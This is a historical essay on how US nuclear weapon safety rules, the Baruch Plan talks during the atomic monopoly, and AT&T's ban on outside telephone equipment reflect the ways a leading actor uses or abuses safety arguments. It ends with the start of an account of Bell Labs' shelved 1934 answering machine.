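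Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons, set two main limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, these were one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe to a standard of one in a million. The earliest sealed-core weapons had faced looser requirements, from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000.

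Nobody could confirm the new limits by counting accidents. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If all 32 had carried the same risk, this record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 9 per cent per accident, which is about 90,000 times Walske's limit. The evidence is even weaker than this because the early accidents involved bombs without cores.

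### The accidents of the 1960s

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, so it went through much of the sequence it would have followed in an attack. Weaver cites a later memorandum by Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, who found that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed or operated during the break-up and fall. One low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

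Before the Goldsboro crash, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better. It came out of the 1957 review, and kits were ready for the Air Force to install. After the crash, the Air Force withdrew bombs of that type from duty until it had fitted the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such repairs reached the weapons in time.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft above Palomares in Spain. The explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, but neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The Air Force ended its airborne patrols with nuclear weapons the next day. The Walske letter followed within eight weeks, but Stevens dates the work on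 numerical limits to 1967 and 1968, so Thule was not the letter's only cause.

Sandia's new safety group then tested what happened to components in a fire. Earlier engineers had assumed that soldered joints would melt and break a circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. The group found that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. It displayed the results to managers and visiting officials in a "burned board room". From 1968 to 1970, Sandia also ran a project to design a "super-safe" bomb.

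The redesign that followed put the parts needed for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier against stray electricity. Switches in the barrier, called strong links, open a path only when they receive a particular pattern of signals. A typical pattern has 24 steps with two possibilities at each, so there are about 17 million possible patterns. Most strong links lock after one wrong attempt. Because no barrier survives every fire, the designers also included weak links, essential components that fail at lower temperatures than the barrier. In a fire, the weapon should therefore stop working before electricity can reach the detonators.

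### Did danger or free time produce the safety work?

The dates suggest that most of the work on weapon safety was a response to danger. During its four-year monopoly, the United States neither set a numerical limit on accidental nuclear explosions nor created a system for reporting accidents. It did both later, when it had a nuclear rival and kept complete weapons on alert. At least at first, the change in deployment explains more than the accidents do, because the 1957 review came before any known accident with a sealed-core weapon. Accidents mattered more in the 1960s. Donnell (2011) judges in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that the warnings of the late 1950s led only to minor changes and that the accidents of the 1960s showed the need for a new approach.

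It is largely true that a bomb kept in pieces needed very little safety engineering. The list of recorded accidents begins in 1950, with five that year, and none of them risked a nuclear explosion. A leader is not careless if it declines to spend more on a danger it has already removed.

Even without its core, a bomb could kill its handlers. At a training exercise that Stevens watched in 1952 or 1953, a technician pulled out a plug to make a practice warhead safe, and this fired the detonators. If the warhead had contained real explosive, everyone in the building would have died. Engineers could have looked for such faults in the 1940s and kept records of accidents. No accidents are known from 1945 to 1949, but that may be partly because no records were kept before 1958.

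Reactors are a fairer test than weapons of whether a leader uses its time for safety, because a reactor has to be assembled to run. The Commission acted early on reactor safety, without a disaster to prompt it, which shows that a leader with time can use it for safety when it recognises a danger. The deaths at Los Alamos show that time was not enough, since the scientists there understood the danger well and still kept working by hand.

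The lead may have improved safety more by removing the need for bombs that could be used quickly than by funding safety work. No enemy could launch an atomic attack at short notice, so planners could accept bombs that took hours to prepare, and those bombs were safer in storage than their replacements would be for years. This benefit outlasted the monopoly. The Americans relied mainly on bombs with separate cores until about 1957, eight years after the Soviet test, and gave them up as warning times shrank and more efficient designs became available.

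The haste of the following years also suggests that rivalry weakens safety. Tests revealed a fault in a safety switch for one of the first sealed-core weapons, and an engineer named Del Olson had to explain himself to Robert Poole, the Sandia vice-president in charge of development. According to Stevens, Poole made clear that he would accept some loss of safety but not a delay. Olson and his colleagues corrected the fault before the deadline.

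## Did the United States use its monopoly to bring atomic energy under control?

The United States put atomic energy under firm control at home while it had the monopoly, but it reached no agreement with the Soviet Union to limit the bomb. In June 1946 it proposed that an international authority run the most dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and that the United States give up its bombs once the system was in place. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Historians still argue over how serious the offer was and whether Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, would have accepted any offer.

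### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb together during the war, proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed a month later. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) records that the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote and asked it to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national armouries.

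The American government now needed a plan of its own, so Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, that included Groves, Bush and Conant. The committee gave the technical work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer was the board's only nuclear physicist, so he taught the others the science and took the lead in writing their report.

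The simplest plan would have been a treaty banning bombs, with inspectors to check that countries obeyed it. The consultants thought this too weak, because building a power station and building a bomb begin with the same steps. A uranium mine or separation plant looks much the same whatever its owner intends, so inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside a legal plant whose operators might be trying to deceive them. Inspectors would also fall behind technically if governments did all the research while they only carried out inspections. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, stresses that the consultants wanted the international body to be at the forefront of the technology because otherwise it would not recognise a threat.

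The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed barring national governments from dangerous atomic work. An inspector who found a government running its own uranium mine would not need to ask what the uranium was for, because the mine itself would break the rules.

Instead, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that made material for bombs. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own within reach.

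Countries could still run power stations and research reactors under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope so that it would work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. This was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants admitted that a country could undo the mixing with a large effort, and Groves and other critics attacked the idea as soon as the report came out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls the reliance on denaturing misguided.

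### How the American advantage would shrink

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, accepted that the American monopoly could not last. It expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and acknowledged that international control would probably end the monopoly sooner. It therefore proposed to give up the advantage gradually, and treated American knowledge separately from American bombs and factories.

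During the talks, the United States would disclose some theory, mostly about peaceful uses, but almost no practical know-how. Once countries had ratified a charter, the Authority would start by surveying and taking control of the world's ore, and every member would have to share what it knew about raw materials. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos and the stockpile would follow on dates set in the charter. Information about weapons could wait until the Authority was ready to do weapons research.

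The consultants thought the risk was small. The theory they proposed to release might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all, and the rival would still need years to build the factories. Because American plants would stay in place during the transition, the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down. But the report left most of the timetable to negotiation. It did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether it would destroy the existing ones or hand them to the United Nations.

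The plan offered the United States a way to trade a temporary advantage for permanent rules. The country would give up little if others soon caught up, as Bush and Conant expected, but a great deal if Groves was right that they would not. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman believed in early 1946, because of Groves, that the monopoly would last a long time.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

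Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and insisted on changing it. He presented his version to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to stop the Security Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, from vetoing such punishment, though each could still veto the Council's decisions on other matters. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and the Authority would own only the activities that might endanger world security.

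The order of the plan's stages favoured the United States. The first stage was a survey of raw materials, which would reveal Soviet secrets while the Americans kept their bombs and made more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the plan asked it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also put raw materials first, so Baruch was not solely to blame, but he turned what the consultants had presented as a technical necessity into a bargaining position.

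The quarrel over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could take any action, including war, without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was vital that he could hardly give way. The Soviet government also had reason to hold firm, because the United States and its friends dominated the Council and the veto was the Soviets' main protection there.

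Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan on 19 June. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then handle the exchange of information and see that members kept the agreement. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own. Historians generally believe that the Soviet government expected a refusal and wanted its propaganda value, and perhaps some information about the American programme.

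On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not put the plan into effect, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. Its members suspended their discussions in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

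### What the United States did during the talks

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another under water there on 25 July. The military wanted to learn what atomic bombs did to ships, and the Navy wanted to show that it still had a place in atomic war. The tests used two of the country's roughly nine atomic bombs. They were an odd thing to do so soon after a speech about saving the world from the bomb, but they broke no promise, since Baruch had not offered to stop testing.

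The United States also kept making bombs, as the plan allowed. In its first detailed attack on Baruch's proposal, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making them through most of the transition.

While American diplomats were proposing to put all uranium under international ownership, the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. In December 1945 General Groves claimed that the trust he used to buy it controlled 97 per cent of world output. The purchases could have served as a fallback if the talks failed, but they also gave officials a reason to think they could manage without an agreement.

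The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, did the most to protect the American lead. It created a legal category of "restricted data" and set punishments for passing it abroad to harm the United States or help another country. It also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu notes that a treaty on international control would have overridden the Act, so the law did not contradict Baruch's offer. She also thinks the Act's secrecy rules may have made other governments doubt that the Americans would ever give up their monopoly.

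Britain had particular reason to complain. Its scientists had joined the American project during the war, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue the partnership afterwards. Most officials did not know about the agreement, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. The Act cut Britain off, so the United States was protecting its lead even from an ally that posed no threat. Britain still caught up by building its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

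### Was the offer serious?

Those who blame Stalin have good evidence. After Hiroshima he committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb, and he seems to have feared neither the weapon nor an arms race very much. He firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. On the American side, the consultants sincerely believed that their plan could work. It was extraordinary for a great power to offer to give up a monopoly on such a weapon, even on favourable terms.

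The case against the Americans rests on what they asked for and how they bargained. Their plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets before the United States gave up its bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because failure would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946, when Baruch had only just presented the plan, the administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Oppenheimer, who had wanted an agreement as much as anyone, later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales). He also thought that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why no agreement was reached.

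The two accounts are compatible. Stalin would probably have refused any plan with real inspection, and the Americans probably did not try hard to find one he could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking alone would not have prevented it. This seems right, though Stalin's likely refusal means that nobody can know how much of its lead the United States would have given up.

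The American lead was itself one of the obstacles to agreement, although people who argue for a long lead usually assume that it gives the leader room to arrange safe rules. A country with bombs and a country without them cannot disarm in equal steps. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviet Union could cheat. If the Soviet Union first opened its territory to inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans, they would learn where to aim. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two countries of equal strength, in both atomic and ordinary forces, might have found a fair exchange more easily.

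Secrecy made the American side of the problem worse. Groves controlled what others could know, so he could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked the facts. The secrecy rules silenced Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium and build a bomb fairly soon. Secrecy also hampered military planners, whose plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs when the country had fewer than ten. News of Soviet spies broke in February 1946, perhaps with Groves's help, and turned many Americans against sharing anything. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of the public had already opposed sharing the secret, although 90 per cent expected other countries to have the bomb soon anyway.

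Some officials backed the plan for cynical reasons, and their support helped it become official policy. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of the hands of Congress. Others wanted credit for trying and expected the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. These officials had influence that the idealists lacked, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such backing may be essential to any scheme of this kind. But the officials quickly dropped the plan when it began to look disadvantageous.

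The scientists were indispensable to the planning, since nobody else on Lilienthal's board could have worked out a scheme in such technical detail, but they were much weaker in politics. Truman came to dislike Oppenheimer and called him a "cry-baby scientist", and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists' movement unprepared. Many of its members were busy with the fight over who would control atomic energy at home. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks they put far more effort into that fight in 1946 than into examining the international plans.

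### Civilian control and the president's authority

Supporters of civilian control largely won the domestic political fight over atomic energy. A bill of October 1945 would have kept a strong role for the military. The Atomic Energy Act instead gave the programme to five full-time civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A committee of officers could advise the commissioners on military matters but could not overrule them, and a joint committee of Congress supervised their work.

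The law also covered the bombs. At midnight on 31 December 1946, the Army transferred all atomic weapons and their parts to the new civilian commission, along with the factories and laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress a month later that the transfer had caused no interruption. About 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 contractors' staff carried on as before, and so did weapons production.

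Civilian custody of finished bombs soon annoyed the armed services, which did not want to ask another agency for their most important weapon in an emergency. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, Truman refused their request for custody. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman said that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children.

Truman had reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The original order for the attacks on Japan let commanders drop more bombs as soon as the weapons were ready. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped this and required his express permission for another atomic attack. The Act then let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

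NSC-30, a September 1948 policy paper from the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, put in writing the rule that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons. It also required the armed forces to be ready to use them promptly and to plan accordingly. The paper set no conditions on when or why the president could use them. It also left open whether the United States would use them first, an omission that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to concern about public opinion.

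### Proposals for preventive war

The United States could also have tried to keep atomic weapons under control through preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it becomes strong enough to be dangerous. Several Air Force generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured this, as did some civilians. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, also called for the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace.

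The idea of striking first reached the president through official channels. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the 1947 final report of the board that evaluated the Bikini tests. The board concluded that offence would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack, and that the country should redefine aggression so that American forces could strike an enemy that was preparing to attack. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the relevant paragraphs and left the decision to Truman because it was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, added a letter about a possible law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

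Truman never adopted the policy of preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to the 1940s, when military planners thought mainly about how to win a war. But there is little sign that Truman seriously considered a preventive attack during the monopoly, and many Americans believed their country should not strike first.

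There were also practical obstacles. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. The United States had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, so it could not count on destroying them. The Soviet army would probably have answered an attack by occupying much of Europe. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the population more willing to fight.

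Confidence in the lead probably also helped to keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years saw no need to start a war to preserve it, and many thought alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress might have rallied support for an attack. Open talk of preventive war did grow in 1950, after the monopoly ended. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, called for willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended an attack on the Soviet Union in an interview and lost his post. The government still refused, and a shortage of bombs cannot fully explain why, because the stockpile was much larger by then.

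### What kinds of control the monopoly produced

During its monopoly, the United States set strong rules about who within the country could hold atomic weapons and order their use. But countries did not agree to limit how many weapons each could make, or to put nuclear plants under international ownership or inspection. None of the measures that succeeded required the United States to give up any of its lead. The Atomic Energy Act even combined civilian control with tighter secrecy, which is one reason Congress could pass it while the international talks were making no progress.

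The lack of a rival may have made the domestic rules easier to keep. Truman could refuse the armed services custody of the bombs in 1948 partly because no surprise atomic attack was possible. In April 1951, when the United States was at war in Korea and the Soviets had a bomb, he gave the Air Force nine nuclear cores, and the services took custody of most of the stockpile during the next decade. The president's authority over the use of the bombs lasted longer than civilian custody, perhaps because it slowed the military much less.

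International inspection came only after the monopoly had ended. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear activities that countries still run themselves, but it does not own the world's mines and plants. By then prospectors had found uranium to be far more plentiful than experts believed in 1946, so an authority could no longer hope to control the bomb by owning the ore.

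## Why did the American telephone monopoly keep outside equipment off its network?

AT&T said it kept other companies' equipment off its network because a faulty device could injure its workers or disrupt other people's calls. The danger was real, but the ban was much broader than safety required, and it also protected AT&T from competition. Some form of the ban lasted until the 1970s, when the federal government replaced it with technical standards.

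### How the Bell System got its monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his company from competition until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies then opened, and by 1907 they operated roughly half of the country's telephones. AT&T won back much of the market by buying rivals and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it agreed to connect them. Regulators came to accept that each place should have one telephone company.

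By mid-century, AT&T ran all long-distance service and local service in areas with more than 80 per cent of the country's telephones. Judge James Oakes (1983), in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, distinguishes this monopoly, which regulators treated as lawful, from the one AT&T held over telephone sets and office switchboards without that approval. AT&T kept control of this equipment by cutting off customers who attached anything it had not supplied.

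The ban was part of AT&T's tariffs, the lists of prices and conditions that a telephone company files with its regulator. *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, from the online History of Computer Communications, dates the wording to 1911 and reports that AT&T applied it even to plastic covers on the directories in public telephone booths. State regulators approved the ban, as did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over regulation of interstate service in 1934.

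### The network-integrity argument

Telephone customers share cables, amplifiers and switches, so a fault in one person's equipment can harm other people. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), a study for the FCC, describes four ways this can happen.

| Fault in the customer's equipment | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Dangerous voltage reaches the line | Shocks telephone workers, who handle wires with bare hands |
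| Signal is too strong or at the wrong frequencies | Leaks into other calls, overloads shared equipment or interferes with the network's own signals |
| The two wires of the line are electrically unbalanced | Causes interference and loss of privacy on that line and others in the same cable |
| Dialling signals are distorted | Produces wrong numbers, ties up equipment and causes billing errors |

Customers could also gain by breaking the rules. A business sending computer data could reduce its own errors by transmitting a stronger signal, which would cause interference for other users.

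AT&T concluded that it had to control every part of the system because, if outsiders supplied some of the parts, nobody would be responsible for making the whole thing work. It also expected outside manufacturers to resist improvements to the network that made their products obsolete. These are reasonable worries, and they show that somebody must check the equipment, but they don't show that the company doing the checking should also be the only one selling it.

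### Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T warned sellers and users that its tariff forbade the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation complained to the FCC.

The cup had no electrical connection to the network, so most of the usual dangers did not apply. AT&T claimed that the clumsy attachment would cause people to leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC called "largely conjectural". AT&T's better argument was that the cup muffled speech, so the person at the other end got a worse call. The FCC found that a cup pressed tightly to the face could weaken the sound by up to 13 decibels, to about a twentieth of its power. On 21 December 1955 the FCC dismissed the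 complaint, ruling that this "public detriment" justified the ban despite the benefit of privacy.

A federal appeals court set the decision aside on 8 November 1956. AT&T had accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece for privacy, and Judge David Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, noted that a hand muffled speech at least as much as the Hush-a-Phone did. Both affected only the two people talking. The ban therefore interfered with the subscriber's right to use the telephone "in ways which are privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this test, AT&T could still ban a device that might electrocute a line worker, but not one that merely made its owner's calls sound worse.

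Bazelon also thought the procedure looked unfair. AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, but a competitor needed the FCC's permission before selling any. In this case the FCC had taken more than four years after the final oral argument to reach essentially the same decision as its first.

### Carterfone

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did no harm. AT&T's new tariff allowed some harmless accessories, but still banned direct electrical connections and anything that joined its lines to another communications system. The FCC let the tariff take effect, even though the tariff banned devices because of how they connected, whether or not they were harmful.

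The new tariff kept out the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, began selling in 1959. It linked telephones to two-way radios, so someone in a remote place such as an oil rig could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio base station put the telephone handset in a cradle, which passed the conversation between the two systems without a direct wire connection. Carter had made about 4,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used them. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the technical questions to the FCC.

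The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm, but he still thought a general ban on such devices was a sensible precaution. On 26 June 1968, the FCC struck down the whole ban and held that it had been unlawful from the start. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote that it did not matter whether the telephone companies had known the Carterfone was harmless, because they had banned it without regard to its effects. The companies had also discriminated by allowing their own connecting devices.

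Johnson also rejected AT&T's case for sole control. The company could protect the network without excluding harmless devices, because it could still refuse harmful ones and set reasonable technical standards. It could also keep improving the network and revise its standards accordingly. People whose equipment no longer met the standards would have to modify it or stop using it.

### The protective box

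AT&T set up a group in 1967 to review its tariffs. The group considered certification, a system in which any device that met published standards could connect directly. According to AT&T, the group thought this was technically feasible but feared antitrust trouble if the company judged its competitors' products. The group also worried that people would install good equipment badly.

In October 1968 AT&T filed tariffs that allowed customers to connect outside equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box between the equipment and the telephone line. AT&T supplied, installed and maintained the box, and charged for it. AT&T also insisted on providing the dial or other device that sent signals to control the network. The FCC let the tariffs take effect that December but said it was not approving them.

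Oakes reports that Litton, which sold office telephone systems in the early 1970s, complained that the box alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T. Few people would buy their own telephone on those terms. In the federal antitrust suit that led to the breakup of the Bell System, the government produced evidence that the boxes were often late or unavailable and made customers doubt the safety of outside equipment. Judge Harold Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, found this evidence credible, but he ruled before AT&T had presented its defence. About 1.16 million boxes were in use by July 1978.

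### The 1970 study and the registration programme

The National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with AT&T that connecting outside equipment without controls could harm workers, property and service, and that the signal limits in the new tariffs were technically sound. But it found two acceptable ways to prevent the harm. AT&T could keep supplying protective boxes, or a federal agency could authorise a programme of standards, equipment testing and licensed installers. The panel rejected letting manufacturers approve their own products, because substandard equipment would inevitably reach the market.

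The panel was less impressed by the boxes. Some gave more protection than necessary, and some were complicated, only marginally effective and liable to make service worse. AT&T blamed this on how quickly it had introduced them. The panel also doubted that certification would slow AT&T's own innovation much, and thought it would give other companies more freedom to innovate. AT&T later told the court in the Litton case that the study had favoured the box on balance, but in its summary the panel accepted both methods on technical grounds and left questions of cost and economic policy to the FCC.

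In June 1972 the FCC convened a joint board with state regulators to consider direct connection. Many state regulators sided with AT&T. They feared that local rates would rise if telephone companies lost equipment revenue, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. In September 1973 John deButts, AT&T's chairman, publicly opposed certification and warned of a "perhaps irreversible threat" to the network if responsibility for it were divided.

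The FCC adopted a registration programme in the autumn of 1975. Manufacturers could register equipment that met federal technical standards, and customers could then plug it in without the protective device AT&T had required. In 1976 the FCC extended the programme to office switchboards and multi-line telephones with built-in protective circuits. In April 1978 it dropped the circuit requirement for equipment that was properly registered and installed. State regulators fought the programme in court until October 1977, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

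### Was there any harm to the network?

In 1973 the state regulators' national association and seventeen state commissions published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment. They concluded that this equipment had reduced the quality of telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Because AT&T's telephones also broke down, faults in outside equipment alone could not show that it was worse.

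When the FCC adopted registration, it found that customers had long used outside equipment without a protective box and with "no demonstration" of harm to the network. Their experience is better evidence than that of customers with the box, which might have prevented any harm. AT&T's own internal reports support the finding. According to one from about 1971, the telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm", even though some outside equipment had been connected for a long time. According to another, from 1972, unauthorised equipment had spread without producing evidence of harm to anyone.

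Litton argued on appeal in 1982 that AT&T had still not shown a single case of a competitor's equipment harming the network. By then, customers had been able to connect registered equipment directly for several years. This suggests that registration worked, but we can't infer much from it about what would have happened without any standards.

At least one outside product did have a dangerous fault. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to connect a battery-powered answering machine without AT&T's box. The machine had a design error that could cause harm in some circumstances, although the FCC had assumed that four batteries could do no damage. Phonemate agreed to put protective circuitry from AT&T in every machine, which also showed that the protection could go inside the product.

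### How to tell a safety reason from a safety excuse

A safety reason justifies only as much restriction as the danger requires. When a leader uses that reason to restrict more, the extra restriction protects its lead, even if the danger is real and the leader's engineers are sincere.

An outsider can check whether a rule separates harmful products from harmless ones. AT&T's ban did not separate them, since it covered a cup with no electrical parts. A blanket ban can be justified if testing each product is too difficult, but the FCC concluded that standards would be no harder to enforce than the ban.

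Another useful check is whether the leader applies the rule to itself. Oakes describes two Atlanta hotels that used the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, needed no protective box, but the hotel that bought directly from the manufacturer did. AT&T could reply that it knew who was maintaining the first switchboard, but it required the box on the second no matter how well the owner maintained it.

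A leader worried about a danger should want to measure it and welcome another way to prevent it. AT&T conceded that it had no statistically meaningful data on harm while the box was compulsory. Its fear of judging competitors' products was a good reason not to run a certification scheme itself, but it also opposed a government-run scheme, which would have removed that problem.

AT&T's internal papers are more direct evidence of its motives, though outsiders saw them only because of lawsuits. Early in 1968, a company task force told to make the strongest possible case against customer ownership called the proposed box a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to people who wanted their own equipment. In 1972, an AT&T executive described the box as the last hardware barrier between the company and unlimited competition. The jury in the Litton case found that AT&T had acted in bad faith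 in filing the 1968 tariffs and in opposing certification. It awarded about $92 million, an amount then tripled by law, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

Litton chose the documents that helped its case, and the appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T managers disagreed about the box, and some had recommended dropping it. Many who defended it may have believed the danger was real. But AT&T had a strong interest in believing that, so their sincerity is weak evidence that the rule was necessary.

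### What the engineers got right

AT&T's engineers were right about how equipment could harm the network. The registration programme's technical standards provided much of the protection that AT&T had sought through the ban and the box, and they applied to equipment from any manufacturer. Customers gained the right to choose their telephones, as long as the equipment met those standards.

AT&T could have done much of this work earlier. It had barred outside equipment since at least 1911, it knew more about the network than anyone else, and for most of that time it had no serious competitor. It knew enough engineering to set sound limits on signals within months of losing the Carterfone case. But while the ban lasted, it had little reason to work out how other companies' equipment could connect safely, because doing so would have helped its competitors.

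## What did the American telephone monopoly do with the inventions of Bell Labs?

AT&T used most of Bell Labs' inventions in its own network and licensed many of them to other companies, often under pressure from federal antitrust lawyers. It held back a few that its managers thought would harm the telephone business. The best documented of these is an answering machine that a Bell Labs engineer built in 1934.

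### Hickman's answering machine

The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen built the first magnetic sound recorder in the 1890s. It recorded on steel wire, which had to run at six feet a second or more to capture high frequencies. At that speed the wire quickly wore away the magnetic poles it touched. Bell Labs decided in 1930 to fund research on magnetic recording, and Clarence Hickman took it up as his first job there.

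Hickman used thin steel tape instead of wire. He placed two magnetic poles directly opposite each other, one on each side of the tape, to magnetise it through its thickness. Poulsen's machine had magnetised the wire along its length, which used much more wire for each second of sound. Hickman's *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* reported good results at 16 inches a second, and speech often needed only eight. A coil of tape nine inches across ran for half an hour, and users could erase and reuse it. Hickman said the idea "did not require much brain" in a 1978 letter, which Brady (1999) reproduces in *Clarence Hickman #2*.

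The answering machine used this recorder. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave their own, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. The machine also did well in limited field tests. Most of the story comes from the historian Mark Clark, who found Hickman's notebook in the company archive and published his research in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) follows Clark in dating the prototype to 1934. A column in Communications of the ACM gives early 1935, but this is probably a mistake, because the column is nearly identical to Tim Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, a 2010 book excerpt that gives early 1934.

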